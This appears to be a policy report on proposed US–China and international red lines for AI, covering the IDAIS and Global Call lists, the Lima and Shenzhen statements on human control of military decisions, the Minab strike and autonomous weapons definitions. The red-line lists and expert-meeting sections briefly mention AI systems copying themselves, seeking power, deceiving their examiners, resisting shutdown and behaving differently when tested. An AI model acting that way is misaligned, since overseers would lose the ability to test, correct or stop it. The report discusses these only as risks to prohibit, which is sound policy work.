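# International red lines on AI: proposals for a US–China agreement on prohibited capabilities

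## What a red line on AI is

A red line on artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated limit that a party commits not to cross, whatever the benefit. Proposed red lines range from letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to building AI far more intelligent than people. Scientists, former officials and campaigners want governments to adopt such limits, and much depends on the United States and China, where most of the world's advanced AI development takes place. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

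### The technical vocabulary

The systems at issue are models, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. To train a model, a developer feeds it large amounts of text, images or practice tasks and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a developer cannot take back an open-weight model, which is one whose weights anyone may download. Compute is the processing used to train or run a model, and engineers measure it in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. An agent is a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions with tools such as a web browser or a programming terminal.

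The word "superintelligence" now has two meanings. Developers and researchers use it for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a report on a closed-door expert meeting in December 2025, uses it in much the same sense. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes such an intellect as hypothetical.

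The US government, however, uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever they used to write "AI". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that the definition comes from existing federal law and covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans set. That includes spam filters, so a ban on "super intelligence" in this sense would outlaw the whole AI industry. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* covers a November interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "SI" should not be autonomous in major military actions. He was talking about military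 AI of every kind, including the systems that armies have today.

### Lines, thresholds and standards

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The words "under any circumstances" distinguish a red line from a risk threshold, which marks the point where an unmitigated risk becomes intolerable. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Under its internal framework, OpenAI similarly undertakes to halt development above a critical level of cyber-offence capability, but only until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Call's organisers stretch the term "red line" when they cite such company frameworks as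 red lines already in operation.

The published lines are often less absolute than the definition. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a group of Chinese and Western scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposes that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This wording permits copying with approval, so its strictness depends largely on whether a person must examine each request or a manager can sign off once as a formality.

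A safety standard sets conditions on an activity that remains lawful, such as which tests a developer must run before release or who audits them. A confidence-building measure does not restrict what either side may build. One example is the channel Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 for warning each other of serious AI incidents. It makes it less likely that one government will mistake an accident for an attack.

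### What the line runs around

What a red line prohibits matters as much as how firm it is, because it determines who can break the line and who can notice a violation. The Call's organisers divide red lines into uses (what people may do with AI) and behaviours (what the systems can do). Their "behaviours" category combines what a system does with what it could do if someone asked, and a treaty drafter would want to separate the two. Red lines could also apply to research activities or physical inputs.

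A red line can prohibit a use of AI, such as handing the decision to launch nuclear weapons to an AI system. Only a nuclear-armed state can do this, and within it, only the few people who design and run the command system could do it or would know about it. A rival can't use satellites to find out whether a human weighs the launch decision or software makes it, so it has to rely on trust, leaks or espionage.

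Self-copying is a behaviour, so the AI system itself commits the breach, conceivably against the wishes of everyone who built it. The developer's monitoring staff or the owner of the machines the copy had spread to would probably notice first. A government that signs a ban on self-copying promises to make its companies prevent it. That promise is harder to keep than one about the government's own conduct.

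A red line on a capability applies earlier. Suppose that states forbid models that can give substantial help with designing a biological weapon. A developer could cross that line as soon as training ends, before anyone uses the model, and would only find out by testing it. One method is the uplift study, which compares what people achieve alone, what they achieve with the model's help and what the model achieves by itself. The experts whom The Future Society convened recommended such studies for measuring manipulation. They also worried that models may behave differently when they detect a test, which could make the results unreliable.

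States could instead prohibit a research activity. One idea from the same meeting was to ban outright any model that updates its own weights in real time, because its capabilities might change faster than people can follow. Only a laboratory with an advanced model could do much harm by breaking this ban. Its engineers would be the most likely to see a violation, and an inspector would need access to code and logs.

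Compute is easier to observe because it is physical. IDAIS called for governments to register training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Some proposals to ban superintelligence include a compute cap, which would prohibit runs above a threshold rather than only require their registration. Few organisations own enough chips to exceed a high cap, and outsiders can look for the large amounts of power and specialised hardware that their data centres need. But compute is only a proxy for the danger. Participants in the December 2025 meeting pointed out that better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability requires, so a cap that is strict today may be lax in two years. In general, the more directly a red line targets the feared harm, the harder it is for a rival government to check compliance.

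### Statements, commitments and treaties

A red line also needs an instrument, and the least formal is a leaders' statement. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House wording quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). The Call's organisers count this as a principle that the two countries have already agreed. But MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the declaration was not a formal agreement. They say the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but each kept to the policy for its own reasons, and neither's restraint depended on the other's. They are surely right about the legal form, so either government could change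 its policy without breaching an obligation to the other.

In a politically binding commitment, states adopt an agreed text and expect one another to honour it, but a breach carries no legal penalty. The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which the organisation's member states adopted in 2021, is roughly of this kind. It calls for a prohibition on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance.

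A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it. The first treaty on AI was the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, but according to the Call it does not regulate the technology as such. A treaty may therefore require little of its parties, while two presidents may jointly declare an absolute prohibition that has no legal force. The organisers of the Call want any future treaty on red lines to include a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can check, and an independent body to oversee both.

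### The two published lists

The scientists' list dates from 10–11 March 2024, when IDAIS held its second dialogue in Beijing. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University. On the second day the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account by the organisers, who had an interest in reporting a good reception. The meeting produced no Chinese commitment.

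The Global Call followed in September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's 80th session, and reached a wider public. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have now signed, including 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Bengio, Hinton, Yao and Xue signed this one too, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's security chief Jason Clinton, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The call has supporters inside the AI industry in both countries, although an employee's signature does not commit the employer.

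| Subject | IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, examples |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying and self-improvement | None without explicit human approval and assistance | No systems capable of it without explicit human authorisation |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No substantial help with design; no breach of the biological or chemical weapons conventions | No deployment of systems that ease their development or violate those conventions |
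| Cyberattacks | No autonomous attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | No uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Power seeking | No actions that unduly increase a system's own power and influence | – |
| Deception | No ability to mislead designers or regulators consistently about the other lines | No AI that poses as a human without disclosure |
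| Shutdown | – | No systems that people cannot terminate at once after losing control of them |
| Nuclear command | – | No delegation of launch authority or critical command decisions |
| Autonomous weapons | – | No killing without meaningful human control and clear accountability |
| Surveillance | – | No social scoring or mass surveillance |
| Mass persuasion | – | No manipulation of large populations by systems that out-persuade human experts |
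| Children | – | No child sexual abuse material; no hidden or manipulative dealings with minors |

The Beijing list covers only what AI systems do or enable, not what armies and police forces do with them. Its line on deception supports the others, because a model that can reliably fool its examiners makes every other test worthless. The scientists said developers should have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, and asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A later statement from Venice, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, proposes that developers show this to their own national authorities. By 2026 the group had turned to nearer dangers. Its London Declaration, summarised in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), warns that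 non-state actors with little skill will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

The Call's organisers offer the entries in the table's right-hand column as illustrations, endorse none in particular, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The 300 signatories did agree that governments should draw some lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

The organisers' own plan for that date was more modest than the appeal, since it would lead only to the start of negotiations. By the end of the year, either someone would initiate a General Assembly resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would launch treaty talks through a joint ministerial statement. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 was to do the preparatory work and produce an outcome document summarising clear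 and verifiable lines. Tanner and colleagues report that some of the experts who reviewed that session afterwards found it abstract and high-level. The next session is not until May 2027.

With less than a month left, governments will not deliver the agreement the Call demanded. In September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (quoted in Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 21 November, states extended their talks on autonomous weapons to 2028 without committing to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Three days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries for a global framework on AI risks within a year, which in effect moves the target to late 2027 (Euronews, *UN chief urges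 nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). A General Assembly committee split by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, even over a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in convening talks on non-military AI. The United States and the European Union were both among the objectors (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

### How experts tried to define the unacceptable

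Agreeing that red lines on AI should exist is easier than agreeing on what they should be. At the Athens Roundtable, held in London on 4 December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in discussion groups to work out what the lines would be. They came from governments, universities, civil society and frontier AI companies, and spoke on condition that their remarks not be attributed. Each group named risks that should never be permitted, then asked whether a prohibition would be politically feasible, whether a breach could be measured, and whether the wording was clear enough. The Future Society sorted the results into seven domains: manipulation and children's safety; loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber-offence; AI control of critical infrastructure; autonomous weapons and military escalation; and human rights and justice. The specific lines within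 these domains gathered notable support but no full consensus.

Weapons of mass destruction were the easiest red line to define, because the biological and chemical weapons conventions already set out what is forbidden. Several participants preferred to extend those treaties to AI through court rulings rather than risk a new, weaker text. The other red lines were harder to define. Participants could not settle how much influence counts as "material" manipulation, or how to prove that a chatbot caused a psychological injury that appeared months later. Self-improvement is a matter of degree, since AI systems already help to train other AI systems, so any cut-off will look arbitrary to those who exceed it. A rule that requires human control over weapons is easy to satisfy on paper if the human simply approves whatever the machine proposes.

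Because of these difficulties, the participants broadly favoured writing red lines into procurement rules, financing terms and sector regulation over waiting for an ambitious treaty. Many warned that lines without technical verification would be purely symbolic. The organisers of the Global Call also claim that the same six risk domains surfaced "independently" at every workshop they held. The agreement carries some weight, but "independently" is too strong. The Future Society co-launched the Call and also organised the London meeting, whose agenda built on the Call, so a similar list was to be expected.

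### Washington and Beijing in December 2026

The United States and China have stated some shared principles on AI but have no binding treaty. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, both governments confirmed plans for official talks on AI, and the incident channel followed in September. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, according to an interview with Bessent, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a broader and vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would operate or who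 would monitor it. They also have not decided which operations count as major. The understanding covers a use of AI and does not restrict what laboratories in either country can build. Bessent insisted in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead.

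## Human control over nuclear weapons and major military operations

American and Chinese leaders have jointly endorsed one kind of red line, which reserves the gravest military decisions for people. The Lima statement covers nuclear weapons. According to the Trump administration, the understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen covers major military operations in general.

### The Lima statement

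Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) has one sentence on nuclear weapons, in which the leaders affirmed "human control over the decision" to use them. In the next sentence, they stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The nuclear sentence sets a red line, but the one on military AI does not prohibit anything.

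China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts the next day. A spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), includes both sentences in nearly the same words as the American text. The formal readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear sentence but omits the one on military AI.

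China seems to have been reluctant to make such an agreement. *Reading between the lines*, from Australia's Lowy Institute, cites earlier reports that the United States had been pushing for one. Formal US–China talks on AI in Geneva that May had probably not covered nuclear decisions, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. After the Lima meeting, a journalist reminded Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, that China had recently declined to sign a Seoul conference text on keeping AI out of nuclear launches, and asked whether its position had changed. Sullivan said only that the two sides had lacked this agreement a year earlier and now had it, according to the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

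### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The Shenzhen understanding is broader but much less solid. Bessent described it on CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after the meeting, and The Straits Times quotes three slightly different versions from him. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and that nobody should launch a major operation without a human being involved. A rule about "any military decisions" would apply even to the choice of a single target, whereas one general could satisfy a rule about launching major operations by giving one order at the start of a war.

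"Involved" is also weaker than "control". Under the Lima wording, people control the decision, whereas in Bessent's first version the AI makes the decision and a person has some part in it, which might only be watching a screen.

The Chinese account refers only to keeping AI under human control and does not mention military operations. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) presents even that as Xi's own view. This was probably deliberate, because the same report describes an action plan for the overall relationship as something the two sides "agreed". The Chinese embassy in Washington used the same wording that day, according to the Dutch news report *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* (Nieuws.nl). Xi had already called for AI development to stay "always under human control" at the White House in September, when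 Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

None of this shows that Bessent invented the agreement. The formal Chinese readout from Lima also left out a sentence on military AI, but the Chinese spokesperson's summary shows that Beijing had accepted it. By contrast, the US broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included the agreement, so the only evidence for its content is what one American official said on television.

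On 20 November, Trump told the press that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). On the same trip, Trump and Xi also met President Vladimir Putin of Russia. The meeting was an obvious occasion to bring a third nuclear power into the Lima statement, but KJZZ reports only an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks.

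### Four stages of control

"Human control" can mean quite different things, depending on where in the process the human sits. It helps to divide a military action into four stages:

- **Information:** sensors, analysts and databases build up a picture of what is out there.
- **Recommendation:** staff or software turn that picture into options, such as a ranked list of targets.
- **Decision:** someone with authority chooses an option or rejects them all.
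- **Execution:** forces carry out the order, and someone may still be able to call it off. Weapons that choose their own targets take people out of this stage.

The Lima statement and, more loosely, Bessent's description of Shenzhen cover the decision itself, but not the information and recommendations that lead to it. A person who makes the decision may control very little if software has handled every earlier step. Approval gives that person real control only if they have time to think, can check the recommendation against a source other than the system that produced it, and are free to reject it.

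Armies hope to save time by using AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. Liao warned that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends.

### Minutes to decide

Nuclear early warning is the hardest case for the Lima wording. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes less, so a president who wants to respond before the warheads land has only minutes. Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports that an attack is almost certainly under way, and the president orders a launch. This would comply with the Lima wording because a human made the decision, even though the president really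 decided only whether to believe the system.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. Petrov's job was to assess warnings, and he had no authority to launch weapons. A government could therefore replace everyone in his position with software without contradicting Biden and Xi's affirmation that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

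Banning AI from early warning may not be a good idea, because faster processing could give a leader more time to decide, and a second system using different sensors could catch the first one's mistake. A better rule might require a person to examine the raw sensor data before any alert goes to the leadership. A promise never to launch nuclear weapons on warning alone would do more to prevent a mistaken launch, though it would have little to do with AI.

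China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, which might make such rules less necessary for it. A country that intends only to retaliate can wait until it is sure it has been attacked, if enough of its weapons would survive. But Dawn also reports a Pentagon estimate that China would probably go from 500 operational warheads to more than 1,000 by 2030 and hold many of them at higher readiness. If higher readiness means being ready to fire on warning of an attack, a Chinese leader will have the same few minutes to decide as an American one.

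### Authority given in advance

Leaders can also make the decision long before an attack. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. One person writes the orders and another acts on them, so people are in control throughout, even if the two never speak.

A state could give a submarine commander's role to software that fires once it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital. Its designers could still argue that a human, the leader who switched it on, had made the decision. The phrase "human control over the decision" leaves open when the person must decide and on what facts. A treaty could close this gap by requiring a person to judge, at the time, that the conditions for launch have been met. States could still delegate that judgment to officers, so a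 government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack could keep its ability to retaliate.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Outside the nuclear field, commanders already approve target lists that software helped draw up. The clearest case comes from the war the United States began against Iran on 28 February 2026. On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed 123 children, according to a Pentagon investigation described in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A UN-backed fact-finding mission put the total death toll at more than 150.

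The Pentagon has not released the investigation, so most of this account comes from officials who described it anonymously to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017 satellite images showed walls separating it from the compound, and a year later they showed a football pitch and children's play markings. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff looked at the building again in later years but did not update the database.

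American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which brings together satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report from March that Maven was also generating and prioritising targets. Preparing target lists used to take hours of staff time, but much of that work took minutes with Maven, according to officials quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people were working in parallel, so that figure does not show how long anyone spent on a given target, but officials said the pace cut into the time for checks.

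The investigators blamed old intelligence, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag out-of-date or conflicting information, but it did not. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for risks to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", as quoted in Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Nothing made public so far suggests that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself.

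It is hard to say how much difference AI made. The US military has made this kind of mistake without it. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, and Washington said its databases still had the embassy at an old address. A slower campaign in 2026 might also have hit the school, since the 2019 warning was missing from the database that planners used. But slower planning would have given someone a chance to look at a recent picture. AI probably contributed by making the pace possible and by giving staff a reason to assume that something else had checked the target.

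### Would a rule that a human be "involved" have helped?

Bessent's rule would almost certainly not have prevented the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, The New Indian Express reports. Washington complied with the rule if it covers whole operations, since it ordered the campaign, and by Cooper's account it also complied if the rule covers each strike. The failure began with the information behind the recommendation and went unnoticed, so the people who approved the strike had no sign that anything was wrong.

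Ordinary procedural rules might have saved the school. A military could require a recent image of every target, or a review by someone trained to look for civilians. It could also limit how many targets one officer may approve in an hour. The law of war already requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, which is much more than having a person "involved". The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was indiscriminate and therefore a war crime. The White House dismissed the finding and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

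Some useful rules might even require more software. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and search for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that the tools had already found anomalies.

### Cheap words or the start of a norm

Sceptics about the Lima statement can cite Sullivan, who announced it. He told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, which suggests that promising not to do so required no concession. He also said he had no assurance that Trump would honour the agreement.

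Sullivan's defence was that "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there". He thought the larger danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. His argument has some merit. Governments are most willing to make a promise before they want to break it, and a general who later proposes to automate a launch decision will have to explain why the president's public commitment no longer applies. China's reported reluctance also supports his view, since a government has little reason to resist a statement it considers empty.

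The argument is stronger for Lima than for Shenzhen. A norm needs wording that both sides accept, so that each can tell the other when it has gone too far. The Shenzhen wording exists only in an American television interview, so an officer in Beijing can't appeal to it. The understanding could also do some harm. The procedure that led to the school bombing in Minab would pass Bessent's test, and a government responsible for such a bombing could cite the understanding as proof that it had acted responsibly.

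The two governments could begin by writing down the understanding and stating which of the four stages it covers, though whether either could check the other's compliance is a separate problem. They could also work through cases together. Liao told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or worsen a war, and said that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". A false missile warning and an out-of-date target list would be good first cases, and neither side would have to reveal secrets to discuss them.

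## Autonomous weapons

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots", though most do not look like robots. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that many military drones are not autonomous, because an operator chooses every target, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI.

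The United States and China both accept that armies should limit autonomy in weapons, but they define the problem so differently that both could sign the same text without giving anything up. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the term "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning, and that people confuse it with narrower terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Depending on the definition, a ban could cover almost every modern air defence system or no existing weapon.

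### The American standard

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. Its main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". It might mean that an officer decides when to turn on a missile interceptor's automatic mode or, for an attack in a city, that someone identifies each building.

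The directive classifies weapons by who chooses the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So a weapon that searches for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, even if a supervisor watches it and can stop it.

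Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will break off or ask for instructions. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons.

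The US government can change the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons at any time. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). If a treaty used the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", each government could still decide for itself what was appropriate.

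Military doctrine is already moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. The guidance describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. It also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements could be true, since the official was describing current practice.

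### China's five criteria

Beijing has proposed a ban, though a very narrow one. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it submitted to UN talks in Geneva, divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- **Lethality:** it carries enough explosive, or has some other means, to kill.
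- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of the conditions or the target.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

The paper suggests a legal ban on weapons that have all five. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, explains that a weapon lacking even one of them may still use autonomy if there is "appropriate" human involvement. Militaries are unlikely to want a weapon with all five, since it would be as dangerous to friendly troops as to the enemy. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would prohibit almost nothing that is legal today.

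Some weapons also fit neither of China's two categories. An acceptable weapon must be one that people can suspend at any time. A drone that attacks only radar stations but cannot be recalled is therefore not acceptable, yet it falls far short of meeting all five criteria for a ban. The Chinese proposal would let each country choose its own measures for regulating acceptable weapons, so each would probably also decide what to do about the drone.

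China has taken this approach for years. Lawfare reports that in April 2018 Chinese diplomats called for a ban days after publishing a position paper with a very similar list of characteristics. A charitable explanation is that Beijing wanted to start with weapons that everyone could agree to reject, and the 2022 paper cites the treaty on blinding lasers as a model. But the paper also warns that general prohibitions could weaken countries' "legitimate defense capabilities", and the narrow definition protects China's own programmes well.

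### Three weapons under three sets of rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants two tiers, but with a much wider ban. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The table applies the American, Chinese and ICRC rules to three kinds of weapon, two of them in more than one version.

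| Weapon | US directive | China's 2022 criteria | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition, operator picks the target | No senior review | Permitted | Outside the ban |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars by itself | Senior review | Not banned; "acceptable" only if people can suspend it | Restricted |
| Ship's missile defence in automatic mode, with a supervisor | Exempt from senior review | Permitted | Restricted |
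| Drone swarm that hunts vehicles in a set area | Senior review | Not banned; "acceptable" only if people can suspend it | Restricted, or banned if unpredictable |
| Drone swarm that hunts people | Senior review | Banned only if it meets all five criteria | Banned |

A loitering munition circles over an area until it has a target, then dives and explodes. In many models, an operator watches the video and picks the target. Israel's Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s, instead homes in on radar signals without an operator's approval. A new American weapon of this kind would need senior approval because radars of a given type are a class of target, not a specific group. The Chinese ban would not cover it because it discriminates between targets and does not learn.

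A ship's missile defence has to react faster than a crew can. A missile skimming the waves at nearly the speed of sound may appear on radar only 25 kilometres away, which leaves about 80 seconds. A supersonic missile leaves much less. The Pentagon therefore exempts such defences from senior review if an operator supervises them, they defend a crewed ship or base, and they fire at objects, not people. The last condition can still fail to protect people, because a system may mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq mistook two allied jets for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The operators could have held fire but trusted the system.

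Swarms are the hardest of the three to classify because the same drones can do different jobs. If an operator marks one column of tanks and the drones divide the vehicles among themselves, the directive treats the swarm as semi-autonomous. If the order is to destroy any armoured vehicle found in a valley over the next two hours, the swarm is autonomous. A supervised swarm that only shoots down objects to protect other drones is autonomous but exempt from review. Supervision is also less effective for a swarm than on a ship, because one person can hardly follow 200 drones closely enough to notice that one is about to make a mistake.

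Another problem is that a definition limited to the drone or missile would not cover targeting software. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the whole chain of targeting software should count as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon might then have to apply its weapons rules to software like Maven, which it used in Iran.

### Why draw the line at people

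Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has a proposal similar to the Red Cross's. The proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict all others, A News reports. The restrictions could limit how long a weapon searches, how large an area it covers and what kinds of object it may attack.

The best argument for treating human targets differently from equipment is that the law protects people according to what they are doing. It is illegal to attack a soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, and a civilian loses protection while taking part in the fighting. A weapon's sensors would have to recognise a raised hand or a dropped rifle, in smoke or at night, when the enemy has strong reason to fake such signals. A warship, by contrast, can be identified by its radar, which gives off much the same signal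 whatever its crew intends.

The distinction has weaknesses. Tanks have crews, who can also try to surrender. A civilian lorry can look just like an army one, so a weapon that attacks vehicles could kill many civilians without "targeting people". A government might also describe an anti-personnel drone as a weapon against rifles. The second part of the campaigners' ban, on weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, would cover some of these cases, but negotiators would have to specify what control requires.

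Even so, the Red Cross line is a much better basis for a treaty than China's criteria. It would ban weapons that armies could build and might want, while still allowing missile defence. It also depends on what a weapon is designed to search for, which an outsider can ask about more definitely than whether human judgment is "appropriate".

### The military case against a ban

Military planners want autonomy partly for speed. A force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, especially when dozens of missiles or drones arrive at once. This is a strong argument for automatic defences, which both the American and the Red Cross rules allow. It is a weaker argument for attacks on people, where seconds seldom decide the outcome and a mistake is harder to undo. Speed can also be dangerous, because two opposing systems that react to each other automatically can turn an accident into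 a battle before either government knows about it.

The second military argument is that autonomy helps drones withstand jamming. Operators control most drones over a radio link, and an enemy can disable a drone by jamming that link. A drone that can finish its attack alone is much harder to stop. But an operator can select the target before the drone loses contact and let software guide it over the last stretch. The Pentagon's directive classes this as semi-autonomous, and none of the main proposals would ban it. A ban might, however, prohibit drones that fly beyond the jamming and choose their own targets there. Jamming also blocks any order to call off the attack, so China's condition that people can suspend a weapon "at any time" would rule out many weapons designed to work under jamming. The American approach of limiting in advance where and for how long a weapon can operate would work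 better, because it needs no radio link.

Ukraine often comes up in this debate. Drones have caused an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in the war there, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The figure shows how much cheap drones matter, but not how much autonomy does, since human pilots have flown most of those drones.

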